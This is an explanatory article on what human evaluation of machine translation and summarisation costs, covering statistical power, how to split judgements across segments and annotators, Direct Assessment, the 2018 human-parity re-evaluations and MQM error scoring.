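# The cost of human evaluation of machine translation and summarisation

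## What a human judgement of a text costs

In human evaluation of machine translation and summarisation, people called annotators judge the quality of texts written by a program. Researchers use these judgements to find out which of several methods works best, and companies use them to decide whether a new model is fit for release. Developers of automatic metrics, which are programs that score a text without a human, use them to check their metrics' scores. The work is slow because annotators have to read every passage with care. They also disagree, so an evaluation needs many judgements before the average is stable.

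A system is a model or service whose output an evaluation compares with that of others. A segment is the unit an annotator judges at one time, usually a sentence or a paragraph with its translation. The protocol is the set of rules for who judges, what they see, what they mark and how the marks become scores. Most evaluations exist to produce a system ranking, the order of the systems by average human score. WMT, the yearly Conference on Machine Translation, publishes such rankings for many language pairs.

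### What annotators judge

A translation can fail in accuracy, by getting the meaning wrong, or in fluency, by reading badly in the new language. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) provides an example with its software, in which a German clause about a very hungry caterpillar hatching has three English versions. "The famished larva hatched" keeps the meaning but uses odd words. "The hungry caterpillar hatched" reads well but drops the "very". The third version is good English but says that the caterpillar eats instead of hatching. Under some protocols, annotators combine all this into one number, such as Direct Assessment's score from 0 to 100, while under others they report each error separately.

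Annotators can judge whether a summary covers the important content, is faithful (states nothing the source does not support) and is readable. Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, surveyed 95 human evaluations from summarisation papers of 2017 to 2019. Of these evaluations, 65 assessed content, 34 fluency and only 8 faithfulness. Judging coverage or faithfulness costs more than judging readability, because the annotator has to read the source document as well as the summary.

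These questions have no single right answer to look up, because a sentence has many good translations and an article many good summaries. A human-written reference is only one of them, and sometimes not the best. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators mark errors in the output of 14 English–German systems and in one human translation. An anonymised online service averaged 0.81 penalty points per segment, against 0.98 for the human translation. Steen and Markert's crowd workers (people hired through an online platform) rated summaries from the BART model 5.25 out of 7 for coherence, and the reference summaries 4.33.

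Human judgements of a text have no answer key, so the nearest thing to a check is how closely two annotators, or one annotator on two occasions, judge the same text. Agreement is often poor. In the *Contrastive ESA* trials, two professional translators scoring the same translation differed by 13 to 20 points out of 100 on average, and the same translator scoring it twice differed by 6 to 14. Agreement on single summaries was also low in Steen and Markert's study, between 0.18 and 0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet when they split their judgements into halves that shared neither annotators nor documents, the system scores from the two halves correlated at 0.91 to 0.98. Paying for enough judgements can therefore produce dependable averages even when individual judgements are unreliable.

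### The cost formula

For one language pair, the cost of an evaluation is roughly:

cost = systems × segments × annotators per segment × time per judgement × hourly wage + fixed costs

The fixed costs cover software, recruiting, training and checking the annotators' work. Wages depend on the number of annotators per segment multiplied by the time each one takes, so adding a second annotator to every segment doubles the wage bill, and so does using a protocol that takes twice as long.

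*Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2026) puts a typical WMT year at about 20 systems, 400 items and 20 language pairs. With one annotator per item, that makes 160,000 judgements. At one minute each, they would take one person about 2,700 hours, or roughly a year and a half of full-time work. The system and item counts are realistic for a single language pair. The paper draws on 290,000 judgements from 37 campaigns between 2023 and 2025, or about 7,800 per campaign, which is close to the 8,000 that 20 systems and 400 items would give.

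One minute per judgement is a fair guess for short texts, but it is low for careful work. In the main English–Japanese trial of *Contrastive ESA*, professional translators marked errors and then gave a score. They took 78 seconds per segment on average when the screen showed one translation at a time. News took 81 seconds, social media posts 55 and narrated videos 100. A different group of annotators, working on fewer systems, took 151 to 167 seconds. At 167 seconds each, the 160,000 judgements would take about 7,400 hours.

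The wage depends on who judges the texts. Steen and Markert set their crowd workers' pay at £7.50 an hour or more, and at £7.50, 2,700 hours cost about £20,000. The same hours from a professional translator, at an illustrative £40 an hour, would cost about £107,000. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), which used professionals, therefore worked out the smallest number of ratings that would still give a reliable ranking.

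Part of what is counted as a fixed cost grows with the number of annotators, because organisers must find, instruct and check each one before getting any useful judgements from them. Organisers therefore have a reason to hire few people and give each of them a lot of work, which can make the results worse in a way the cost formula does not show.

### Why noise multiplies the cost

The number of segments depends on how small a difference the organiser wants to detect. Statistical power is the chance that an evaluation detects a real difference between two systems, and researchers conventionally aim for at least 80%.

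Suppose that annotators score systems A and B on the same n segments, from 0 to 100. Each segment yields a difference, A's score minus B's. Call the standard deviation of these differences s. Their average then has a standard error of s/√n. A test at the usual 5% level counts the result as significant if the average lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of repeated evaluations, the true gap d has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold. Solving for n gives:

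n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

With an illustrative spread of s = 20 points, the formula gives these numbers:

| True gap between the systems | Segments needed | Hours to judge both systems, at one minute per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 196 | 7 |
| 2 points | 784 | 26 |
| 1 point | 3,136 | 105 |
| 0.5 points | 12,544 | 418 |

Halving the gap to be detected between two systems quadruples the number of judgements needed, and so does doubling the spread of the scores. Erratic scoring therefore raises the total cost, because the organiser has to pay for many more hours of annotation at the same hourly rate. On these assumptions, WMT's 400 items are enough to detect a gap of 2.8 points.

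The spread of 20 may be too low. *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT* (Wei, Kocmi and Federmann, 2022) reports standard deviations of 26 to 29 points for single scores. Differences between two systems can vary less than that, because hard sentences and harsh annotators tend to lower both scores. But for s to be as low as 20, the two scores on a segment would have to correlate at 0.7 or more. If they did not correlate at all, detecting a gap of 2 points would take roughly 2,700 to 3,400 segments.

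Data from Microsoft agree better with the formula. Wei and colleagues examined 4,004 comparisons of translation systems there, with about 600 judgements per system, and looked for the gap above which 95% of comparisons were significant. In the ten language pairs with the most data, this gap ranged from 1.0 to 4.4 points, with a median just under 3. The formula gives 2.9 for s = 20, 600 segments and 95% power. So 20 is a usable working figure, though a cautious organiser would run a pilot to measure the spread before fixing the budget.

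A power calculation can overestimate a study's power even when the arithmetic is correct. *This came up in class today and I wanted to repost it* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, uses the same figure of 784 as its example of a study with 80% power, then lists the reasons: real effects are usually smaller than people expect, published estimates exaggerate them, and the calculation leaves out systematic error and variation between experimental conditions.

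Small gaps are common among good systems. In the *Contrastive ESA* trial, the two leading systems scored 80.4 and 80.1 when annotators saw one translation at a time. If 0.3 points were the true gap, confirming it with s = 20 would take about 35,000 segments, and the trial had 97. Better annotators would reduce the number needed only up to a point. In *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level*, Wei and Jia (2021) define a system's true quality as its average score over unlimited human judgements, and then imagine an annotator who scores every output perfectly. Detecting small differences between systems would still take a prohibitive number of that annotator's judgements, because each system is better on some segments and only a large sample shows which is better overall. Evaluation therefore costs more as systems become closer in quality, even if wages and reading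 speeds stay the same.

### More segments or more annotators

Suppose the organiser can afford a fixed number of judgements per system, B. They can go to B different segments with one annotator each, or to fewer segments with k annotators each. Let b² be the between-segment variance, the real variation in quality from one segment to another, and a² the annotator variance, the scatter among annotators judging the same segment. The variance of a system's average score over n segments is:

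(b² + a²/k) / n

Adding annotators per segment reduces only the second term, while adding segments reduces both. Since n = B/k, the expression becomes (k × b² + a²) / B, which grows with k, so one annotator per segment is best.

Wei and colleagues estimate that crowd scores from WMT 2021 had a total variance of 866, of which about 23% reflected real differences in quality between translations. That makes b² about 200 and a² about 666. With 1,200 judgements on 1,200 segments, the system's average has a standard error of 0.85 points. With three annotators on each of 400 segments, the standard error is 1.03, and the organiser would have to buy 46% more judgements to bring it back to 0.85. In one set of English–German scores from professionals, real differences made up 53% of the variance, so using three annotators per segment would take about twice as many judgements as using one to reach the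 same standard error.

In simulations by Riley and colleagues, studies with one rating on each of n documents were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many. They collected nearly 140,000 segment ratings, three for each translation, and drew subsets to simulate thousands of smaller studies. They measured stability by how often a repeated study would put every pair of systems in the same order, counting only pairs that the first study had found significantly different. Their annotators were experienced professionals, and Riley and colleagues warn that the result may apply less well to non-experts. However, Steen and Markert found the same with crowd workers judging summaries. At equal cost, one judgement per summary ranked systems at least as reliably as repeated judgements and gave more statistical power.

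Judgements can be spread over many segments while every system is still judged on the same ones. Zouhar and colleagues prove in their paper on allocation that the estimated gap between two systems is most precise when both are judged on the same items, because item difficulty then cancels out. Riley and colleagues recommend giving all systems' translations of a document to the same annotator, so that the annotator's harshness cancels out too. In their English–German data, this roughly doubled stability compared with assigning translations at random.

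Annotators' errors are not all independent, although the case for one annotator per segment assumes they are. An annotator who prefers the style of system A will prefer it on every segment, so adding segments does not average the preference out. If such preferences vary between people with a standard deviation of p points, they add p²/m to the variance of the estimated gap, where m is the number of annotators in the whole study. If p is 3, for example, preferences alone leave an uncertainty of 1.7 points with three annotators, far more than the 0.7 points that remain from other noise after 784 segments. With 60 annotators, the uncertainty from preferences falls to 0.4 points.

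Steen and Markert simulated the effect of overlooking this. Three annotators judged summaries of all 100 documents, the systems were equally good, and a standard test treated every judgement as independent. The test found a significant difference in about 40% of trials, when it should have found one in 5%. The solution is to use more annotators, each judging different segments, and an analysis that allows for differences between them. Statistical power would be highest if each annotator judged a single document, but Steen and Markert consider that unrealistic because of the cost of recruiting and instructing so many people. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports results on DICES, a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety by people. For a measure based on the average size of errors, the best number of raters per item rose from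 40 to 100 once the analysis followed each rater's behaviour across items.

The comparison above assumes that every judgement costs the same, but an annotator who has already read a source needs less time to judge a second translation of it. In the main *Contrastive ESA* trial, the average time per segment fell from 78 seconds to 54, a saving of 31%, when annotators saw three translations side by side. With four, it rose to 59 seconds. When texts are long, judging several systems on fewer sources can therefore save time.

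A fixed cost per segment, such as that of writing a reference summary, has a similar effect. If that cost is c and one judgement costs j, the best number of annotators per segment is √(a²c / b²j), or one if the result is less than one. With the WMT 2021 variances and c equal to j, the formula gives 1.8, so two annotators would be reasonable.

Some users need reliable scores for single segments, for instance to train an automatic metric or test one sentence by sentence. Spreading the judgements over more segments doesn't help them. With an annotator variance of 666, reducing the standard error of one segment's score to 5 points takes about 27 annotators. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) describes simulations that compare how closely two models match human judgements. The best balance between items and ratings per item depended on the measure.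 When the measure was the average error against the human scores, adding ratings per item helped more than adding items, and even with 1,000 items a significant result needed at least 25 raters on each. When the measure counted how often each model came closer to the human scores, adding items helped more.

### How many judgements researchers actually bought

For a long time, few researchers made such calculations. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) examined human evaluations in papers from EMNLP 2019, a leading conference on language processing. It extracted 117 comparisons between a new model and its best competitor from 41 papers. In 69% of the comparisons, annotators judged 100 items or fewer, and 57% of the experiments had three annotations per item. Many papers left out details needed to check statistical power. The number of ratings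 per item was missing for 34% of the experiments, and the number of workers for 28%.

Card and colleagues used simulations to find out what differences such studies could detect. They estimated from several large datasets how much items and workers vary, generated artificial results with the same variation, and counted how often a test found the difference they had put in. With the level of variation typical of most of these datasets, the most common design, three workers and 100 items, fell short of 80% power unless the gap was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under their more favourable assumptions, a gap of 0.05 still required ten or more ratings on each of 100 items.

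An underpowered study can miss a real improvement, and it can also misstate the improvement's size or direction. Card and colleagues give the example of two dialogue systems, one of which 65% of people prefer. A sample of 100 people will show a significant preference more than 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 will do so only about 30% of the time. The small samples that reach significance are those in which chance has inflated the observed preference, so the published figure will tend to be too large and will occasionally favour the wrong system.

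Card and colleagues' advice to use more workers per item is compatible with the findings of Riley and colleagues and of Steen and Markert, because it addresses a different question. Card and colleagues compared three workers with ten on the same items, so the larger design collected more than three times as many judgements and also involved more people, which dilutes individual preferences. The other two teams held the number of judgements constant. An organiser with money to spare can add workers to a fixed set of items, but one without it should find more items first.

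Later work has mostly found further problems with statistical power. Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, argued that evaluations lose more power when analysts treat ratings such as "good" and "very good" as evenly spaced numbers. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how generated text is evaluated, cites a median of 100 texts per human evaluation. Microsoft's samples were several times larger, but Wei and colleagues found that most of its comparisons still lacked power. The median gap between systems ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 points across language pairs, and in nine of the ten pairs it was too small for the evaluation to detect reliably. They calculated that Microsoft would have needed at least twice as many judgements for half of its past comparisons to reach significance reliably. According to *How Many Human Judgments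 Are Enough?* (2026), many current evaluations of generative models remain underpowered, and readers should often take an inconclusive result as a sign of too little data, not as proof that the models are equally good.

Collecting more judgements will not reveal a difference that the evaluation protocol obscures. Wei and colleagues describe a 2018 study in which annotators, following the usual practice of the time, found no significant difference between human and machine translations of Chinese news. Other researchers re-examined the claim with different forms of evaluation and found significant differences.

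## Crowd workers scoring translations from 0 to 100

The 2018 study of Chinese news used Direct Assessment (DA), in which annotators give each translation a single score from 0 to 100. WMT had adopted DA the year before in place of relative ranking, in which annotators put several translations of the same sentence in order. A crowd worker can score a sentence in under half a minute, for a few cents or less, so organisers could collect thousands of scores and rely on the averages.

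### Relative ranking

In WMT's first evaluation, in 2006, annotators rated fluency and adequacy (how much of the source's meaning the translation keeps) on five-point scales. A year later the organisers also asked them to rank translations from best to worst, and annotators agreed slightly more often when ranking. From 2011 to 2013 the organisers used ranking alone. *Can machine translation systems be evaluated by the crowd alone* (Graham, Baldwin and colleagues, 2015) describes the usual screen, which showed an annotator five translations of one sentence to put in order. Each ordering gave ten pairwise results of the form "A is better than C".

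Ranking became unwieldy as more systems entered. Twelve systems form 66 pairs and twenty form 190, and simulations suggested that the number of judgements needed for a reliable ranking grows with the square of the number of systems. WMT 2012 may have needed up to three times as many judgements as it had. A ranking also discards the size of each difference, so an annotator who slightly prefers A to B gives the same answer as one who finds B unreadable. A translation also tends to get a lower mark when a very good one is on the same screen.

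Consistency was also low, and Graham, Baldwin and colleagues noted in *Crowd-Sourcing of Human Judgments of Machine Translation Fluency* that it was falling from campaign to campaign. Between 2011 and 2014, agreement between annotators ranged from 0.26 to 0.40 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 again means chance. Annotators who ranked the same translations twice agreed with themselves at only 0.41 to 0.58. Most of them were researchers who had entered their own systems, and they slightly favoured those systems even though the screen did not identify them.

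Crowd workers were a cheaper source of judgements. In *Fast, Cheap, and Creative*, Callison-Burch (2009) used Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for hiring people to do very small tasks, to repeat the German–English rankings of WMT 2008. Five workers completed each of 200 screens, at a total cost of $9.75, or about one cent per worker per screen.

A single worker gave the same pairwise answer as a WMT researcher 41% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance and 58% between two researchers. Combining five workers' votes raised agreement to 53%, and giving more weight to workers who usually agreed with the others raised it to the researchers' level. The crowd's system ranking also matched the researchers' ranking about as well as one part of the researchers' judgements matched the rest. However, the most active worker, who completed 190 screens, agreed with the researchers no more often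 than random clicking would. The researchers were developers of translation systems, not professional translators, so the result is weak evidence on whether a crowd can replace translators.

WMT used both crowd workers and researchers in 2012 and 2013, then went back to researchers alone in 2014 because agreement was very low in some language pairs.

### How Direct Assessment works

Graham and colleagues designed DA for crowd workers from the start. Workers see one translation at a time, in black, below a human reference translation in grey. They move a slider to rate adequacy, which is how far the black text expresses the meaning of the grey. The slider has marks at the quarter points but no numbers, and workers cannot change a score later. In separate sessions, workers see only the translation and rate how fluent it is. Graham and colleagues ranked systems by adequacy and used fluency to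 break ties.

Workers accept the task in batches of 100 items:

- 70 translations from the systems under test, in roughly equal numbers from each
- 10 exact repeats of translations from among the 70
- 10 deliberately damaged copies of other translations from among the 70
- 10 human reference translations

For adequacy, a program damages a translation by deleting consecutive words. It deletes three words from a sentence of six to eight, for example, and a fifth of the words from a long one. For fluency, it copies two words into the wrong place. At least 40 other items separate a translation from its repeat or its damaged copy, so the worker is unlikely to remember the earlier score.

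The organisers check whether a worker's scores fall more between a translation and its damaged copy than they vary between a translation and its exact repeat. They don't compare the scores with those of an expert or other workers. If the difference is not statistically significant, they discard all of that worker's scores. Of the 319 workers who judged the adequacy of Spanish–English translations, 94 passed, so the test rejected about 70%. In the trial's other three tasks, it rejected between 43% and 53%.

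Graham and colleagues paid for rejected work unless the worker had clearly cheated or been extremely careless, because an honest worker can also fail the test. For Spanish–English adequacy, they paid for 410 batches and could use 192. At $0.90 per batch, that comes to about 2.4 cents in wages for each usable score. They put the total cost at about $40 per system for each language direction and each of the two questions.

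The low price depended on very low pay. Workers who passed took 25.5 seconds per adequacy judgement, so a batch took about 42 minutes and paid roughly $1.27 an hour. At Steen and Markert's minimum of £7.50 an hour, the same batch would have cost about £5.30. Graham and colleagues tried paying more, but batches at $1 or above attracted many more people who rushed through the work for the money. They concluded that pay had to stay low, at least on a platform where employers had no good way to find reliable workers.

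### Standardising each worker's scores

Some people rarely give a score below 60, while others use the whole slider. DA corrects for this by subtracting the worker's own mean from each score and dividing by the worker's own standard deviation:

standardised score = (score − worker's mean) / worker's standard deviation

Suppose two workers score the same four translations. Worker A is generous and stays within a narrow range, with a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 10. Worker B is harsher and uses more of the scale, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20.

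| Translation | Worker A | Worker B | Standardised score (same for both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 22 | −1.4 |
| 2 | 78 | 46 | −0.2 |
| 3 | 82 | 54 | +0.2 |
| 4 | 94 | 78 | +1.4 |

The raw scores differ widely, but the workers agree completely about which translations are better and by how much. If A had scored translation 3 and B translation 4, the raw scores would have put the worse translation ahead, by 82 to 78. The standardised scores put the two translations in the right order.

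The correction assumes that every worker sees translations of similar quality. If worker B's low scores came from a batch of bad translations, standardising would hide that they were bad, so each batch has to contain roughly equal numbers of translations from every system. With balanced batches, raw and standardised scores gave similar rankings in Graham and colleagues' trial.

That trial repeated the WMT 2012 evaluation of 12 Spanish–English and 11 English–Spanish systems. With equal numbers of judgements, DA found significant differences between 70% of the pairs of Spanish–English systems, compared with 20% for the original rankings. For English–Spanish the figures were 66% and 16%. The comparison is a little rough because it assumes that the ten pairwise results from one ranking screen take as much effort as ten separate scores. Both methods put the systems in broadly the same order, which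 suggests that the extra differences DA found were mostly real, at least for people judging translations one sentence at a time.

### A reference in place of the source

Judging adequacy normally takes someone who can read both languages. But a native English speaker who is shown a reference translation can judge a translation from Chinese without knowing any Chinese, because they only have to compare two English texts. English speakers are far easier to find than bilinguals, and the reference adds no cost because WMT's test sets already include one.

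The saving depends on the reference being right. If its translator left out a clause, a system that translates the clause correctly will seem to have invented it, and the worker cannot tell otherwise. Workers may also give a translation a higher score than an equally good alternative because its wording is closer to the reference.

For *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, the study behind the parity claim, Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) therefore hired bilingual crowd workers and showed them the Chinese source. On average, these workers gave 62.1 to the reference from WMT's 2017 Chinese–English test, 68.5 to a newly commissioned human translation and 69.0 to the best system. Workers scoring that system against WMT's reference would have been comparing it with a worse translation.

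### Re-testing the claim of human parity

Hassan and colleagues defined human parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores of human and machine translations. An evaluation can find no such difference because the translations are equally good, because it collected too few judgements, or because its annotators overlooked errors.

Their evaluation was larger and more careful than most. In each of six rounds, 15 workers each spent about two hours scoring nine sets of translations, three of them human. Each round produced 4,200 scores, or one for every 26 seconds of work. Three rounds used the same sentences and nearly the same workers, to check that the results were stable. Across those three rounds, each set received at least 1,827 scores, and the three new systems were statistically tied with the new human translation. But the workers scored sentences in isolation and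 in random order, and about half of the Chinese sentences were themselves translations from English.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, re-evaluated the same human and machine translations with different annotators and a different unit of judgement. They hired professional translators with an average of 13.7 years of experience, and used only articles originally written in Chinese. Four translators judged adequacy while seeing the source, and four judged fluency from the English alone. Each chose the better of two translations, or a tie, for 55 whole articles and 120 single sentences. A few of these were traps, with the words of one version shuffled.

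| Question | Unit | Machine better | Tie | Human better | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 50% | 9% | 41% | None (p = 0.24) |
| Adequacy | Document | 37% | 11% | 52% | p < 0.05 |
| Fluency | Sentence | 32% | 17% | 51% | p < 0.01 |
| Fluency | Document | 22% | 29% | 50% | p < 0.001 |

On adequacy, professionals who saw single sentences had no significant preference, much like the crowd. They clearly preferred the human translation only when they saw whole articles. Some errors are visible only across sentences. In one six-sentence article about an app, the human translator called the app "WeChat Move the Car" throughout, while the machine used three different names, one beginning with "Twitter", each of which might seem acceptable in a single sentence.

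The study was small. Its sentence-level result for adequacy comes from two translators, because Läubli and colleagues excluded the sentence scores of two others who had already read the same sentences in full articles. Both remaining translators shifted towards the human version when they judged documents, one of them only slightly. Agreement between translators was between 0.13 and 0.32, no better than in WMT's old rankings, although they missed very few of the traps.

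Each translator received $188.75 on average for 175 judgements, or about $1.08 per judgement. This was roughly 45 times the wage cost of a usable DA score in the Spanish–English trial. Part of the difference was payment for more reading, because the articles averaged eight sentences. Not all of that reading affects the result, since Kim (2025), in *Context Is Ubiquitous, but Rarely Changes Judgments*, found that every sentence has some connection to its context but only part of the context influences what annotators decide.

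Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018), in *Attaining the Unattainable?*, separated two other possible causes, the annotators' skill and the origin of the test sentences. Two professional translators and three bilingual language-technology researchers ranked the human translation, Microsoft's system and Google Translate. They worked through 49 articles in order and could see the sentences before and after the one they were judging. The TrueSkill rating method turned their 6,675 pairwise judgements into a score for each translation.

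For sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's system 1.20, a significant difference. For sentences originally written in English, the system scored slightly higher, 1.06 to 0.77, but the difference was not significant. Translated text tends to be simpler than original text, so it is probably easier for a machine to translate again.

The annotators' skill also affected the results. On sentences originally written in Chinese, professionals put the human translation 1.05 points ahead of Microsoft's system, while the researchers put it 0.38 ahead, which was not significant. Agreement was 0.25 between the two professionals and 0.13 among the researchers. These figures are weak evidence about crowd workers, because there were only five annotators and none was a crowd worker. But Toral and colleagues cite an earlier project covering 11 languages,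 in which crowd workers gave machine translations higher scores than professionals did and corrected very little when asked to edit them.

They also reanalysed the scores that Hassan and colleagues had collected from the crowd. When they analysed only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored about 5 points out of 100 higher than Microsoft's system, a significant difference. The crowd had therefore noticed a difference, but the sentences originally written in English had obscured it. Choosing better test sentences would have corrected part of the result without changing the annotators.

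### The limits of averaging

Cheap, noisy crowd scores can still produce a stable ranking of systems, because random errors cancel out over many judgements. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the workers make in the same direction, however many workers there are.

Suppose a human translation is really 4 points better than a machine's, but workers who see isolated sentences miss 3 of those points. As the number of segments n grows, the measured gap settles at 1 point. If the score differences have a spread of 20 points, the typical error of the measured gap is:

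√(3² + 20²/n)

Increasing the number of segments from 784 to 3,136 quadruples the cost but only reduces the typical error from 3.08 points to 3.02. The larger sample gives the organiser more confidence in an answer that is still wrong. Hiring more workers doesn't help either, because they all miss the same errors.

Toral and colleagues' data show something similar. The confidence intervals around the researchers' scores had almost exactly the same total width as those around the professionals' scores, so by that measure the researchers were hardly noisier. The main difference was that the researchers saw a smaller gap between human and machine translations. Toral and colleagues think the researchers missed subtle errors, and more judgements from the same kind of annotator would not have revealed them.

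In 2018 the leading systems still translated each sentence separately, so hiding the rest of the document from raters favoured none of them over the others. But it favoured all of them over human translators, who read the whole article before translating. DA was therefore easier to defend for ranking machines than for testing whether they had caught up with people. Confidence in crowd scores fell further when *Experts, Errors, and Context* compared them with professional translators' error marking, the subject of the next section.

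### WMT changes its annotators

In 2023 WMT stopped using Mechanical Turk workers and reference translations to judge translations into English. Under the new method, described in *Findings of the 2023 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT23)* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2023), annotators saw the source text and scored each of up to ten consecutive segments from a document, then the whole extract. They still used a slider from 0 to 100, now with seven labelled marks. Professional translators and linguists hired by Microsoft judged the Chinese, German and Japanese pairs. Linguists, translators, researchers and students judged the pairs involving Czech.

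The organisers kept the damaged translations, but careless work was now rare. Before computing the rankings, they removed only three of roughly 1,100 batches for failing the quality test, although they had earlier arranged for other annotators to redo some failed work. In the Spanish–English adequacy trial, 65% of batches had come from workers who failed. The extra cost of paying professionals is therefore smaller than the wages suggest, because the organiser can use nearly all of their work.

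Paid bilingual crowd workers from the company Toloka judged translations between English and each of Hebrew, Russian and Ukrainian. When the report went to press, they had not produced enough judgements that met the required quality, and WMT published no official human rankings for those six directions.

The 2023 results also supported the decision to stop relying on references. Professional annotators gave the Chinese–English reference an average score of 76.1, lower than most of the machine translations, the best of which averaged 82.9. The references for Hebrew and English appeared to be edited machine output, although the agency insisted that its translators had worked from scratch. Under the old protocol, workers would have judged translations against these texts as if they were correct.

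Kocmi and colleagues also gave up standardised scores, because standardising can distort comparisons between systems. They averaged the raw scores and spread the systems evenly across annotators so that differences in the annotators' harshness would cancel out. The organisers still aimed for about 1,500 scores per system and suspected this was too few to distinguish systems of similar quality.

Haq, Castilho and Graham (2025), in *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality*, had Mechanical Turk workers judge ten WMT systems by listening to the translations as well as by reading them. The two methods gave largely the same ranking, and listening revealed some significant differences between systems. Crowd workers made both sets of judgements, so the agreement does not rule out a bias that listeners and readers share. But many people now hear translations through a phone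 or an interpreting app. Ordinary listeners are the audience for those products, so their opinions are worth paying for, provided that they give them themselves and do not pass the task to a language model.

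## Professional translators marking and classifying errors

An annotator can give a translation 70 out of 100 without explaining what is wrong with it. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Markus Freitag and five colleagues at Google argued that single scores encourage rushed judgements, and that annotators should list the errors and have a formula calculate the score. They paid professional translators to do this for translations that WMT had already ranked in 2020. The resulting rankings were very different from WMT's, and marking errors cost about three times as much as giving each segment a single score.

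### How MQM turns errors into a score

The protocol is a version of Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a general catalogue of translation errors that came out of two EU projects between 2012 and 2018. Annotators see the source and the translation of a whole document. In each segment they highlight each stretch of text that is wrong, up to a limit of five, and give it a category and a severity. If there are more than five errors, they mark the worst five. Two mistranslated words count as two errors, but if a single stretch contains several errors, annotators mark only the most severe.

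| Category | Errors |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Added, missing, mistranslated or untranslated content |
| Fluency | Punctuation, spelling, grammar, wrong level of formality, inconsistency, garbled characters |
| Terminology | Terms that don't fit the context or that change within the text |
| Style | Awkward wording |
| Locale convention | Wrong format for addresses, currencies, dates, names, telephone numbers or times |
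| Other | Anything else |

Annotators can also record an error in the source, which does not count against the translation. If a segment is too garbled for them to identify separate errors, they mark all of it as a "non-translation".

A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, because it changes the meaning significantly or appears in a prominent place. Readers would notice a minor error, but it would not mislead them. Annotators can log a personal preference as neutral. Each mark then adds penalty points:

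| Mark | Points |
|---|---|
| Non-translation | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral | 0 |

An annotator can mark at most five major errors in a segment, and a non-translation counts as much as all five, so a segment's score runs from 0 (perfect) to 25. Minor punctuation errors count for little because a simple program could correct many of them, such as the wrong German quotation marks that some systems always use. A punctuation error that changes the meaning, such as leaving out the comma in "Let's eat, grandma", is still a major error.

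Suppose a German sentence means "The doctor moved the appointment to Thursday because she was ill", and a system translates it as "The doctor moved the apointment to Tuesday because she were ill". The wrong day is a major error. The misspelt "apointment" and the ungrammatical "were" are minor ones. The segment's score is:

5 + 1 + 1 = 7

If a second annotator overlooks "were" and arrives at 6, and a third considers it a major error and arrives at 11, the final score is the average of the three, 8. A system's score is its average over all segments, and a lower score is better.

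Freitag and colleagues chose the weights partly for stability. They made 10,000 alternative test sets by drawing segments at random from the original one, and counted how often the full ranking of systems stayed the same. With the chosen weights, the ranking stayed the same 39% of the time for English–German and 28% for Chinese–English, so most samples changed the order of at least two systems. Another set of weights reached 43% for English–German but only 19% for Chinese–English.

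The formula also gives long segments more influence than short ones. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) point out in *Error Span Annotation* that a text with two major errors loses 10 points, while the same text written out twice loses 20, although its quality has not changed.

### WMT's 2020 translations, judged again

Freitag and colleagues used two news test sets, with 1,418 English–German segments and 2,000 Chinese–English segments, and ten translations of each segment. Three of the German translations and two of the English ones were human. Six professionals worked on each language pair, and three of them annotated each segment. Every annotator judged all ten translations of a document without knowing where they came from. The study produced about 102,500 judgements, or roughly 7,000 per person for English–German and 10,000 for Chinese–English.

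WMT's original scores for Chinese–English came from crowd workers who compared each translation with a reference. For English–German, researchers and translators judged each translation against the source. The table compares their ranking with the professionals'.

| Translation | WMT rank | MQM rank | MQM points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human B | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Human A | 4 | 2 | 0.91 |
| Human P (heavily paraphrased) | 10 | 3 | 1.41 |
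| Tohoku-AIP-NTT | 3 | 4 | 2.02 |
| OPPO | 2 | 5 | 2.25 |
| eTranslation | 9 | 6 | 2.33 |
| Tencent | 6 | 7 | 2.35 |
| Huoshan | 7 | 8 | 2.45 |
| Online-B | 5 | 9 | 2.48 |
| Online-A | 8 | 10 | 2.99 |

The professionals put all three human translations ahead of every machine translation. Linguists had reworded one of the three as much as possible, and WMT's annotators had put that one last. Freitag and colleagues think that less expert annotators prefer literal translations because they are easier to check.

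For Chinese–English, WMT had ranked a human translation below all eight machine systems, but MQM ranked it above them all, with 3.62 error points against 5.03 for the best machine. The two rankings agreed on only 18 of the 36 pairs, as many as expected by chance. Among the machines alone they agreed on 18 of 28 pairs, so the human translation accounted for 8 of the 18 disagreements.

MQM differed from WMT's evaluation in both the annotators and the task. To separate the effects of these two changes, Freitag and colleagues also had crowd workers and a different group of professionals give each segment a simple score from 0 to 6. The professionals' simple scores ranked every human translation above the machine translations and mostly agreed with MQM on the order of the machines. Most of the correction to WMT's ranking therefore came from hiring professionals, and their simple scores cost about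 the same as the crowd's.

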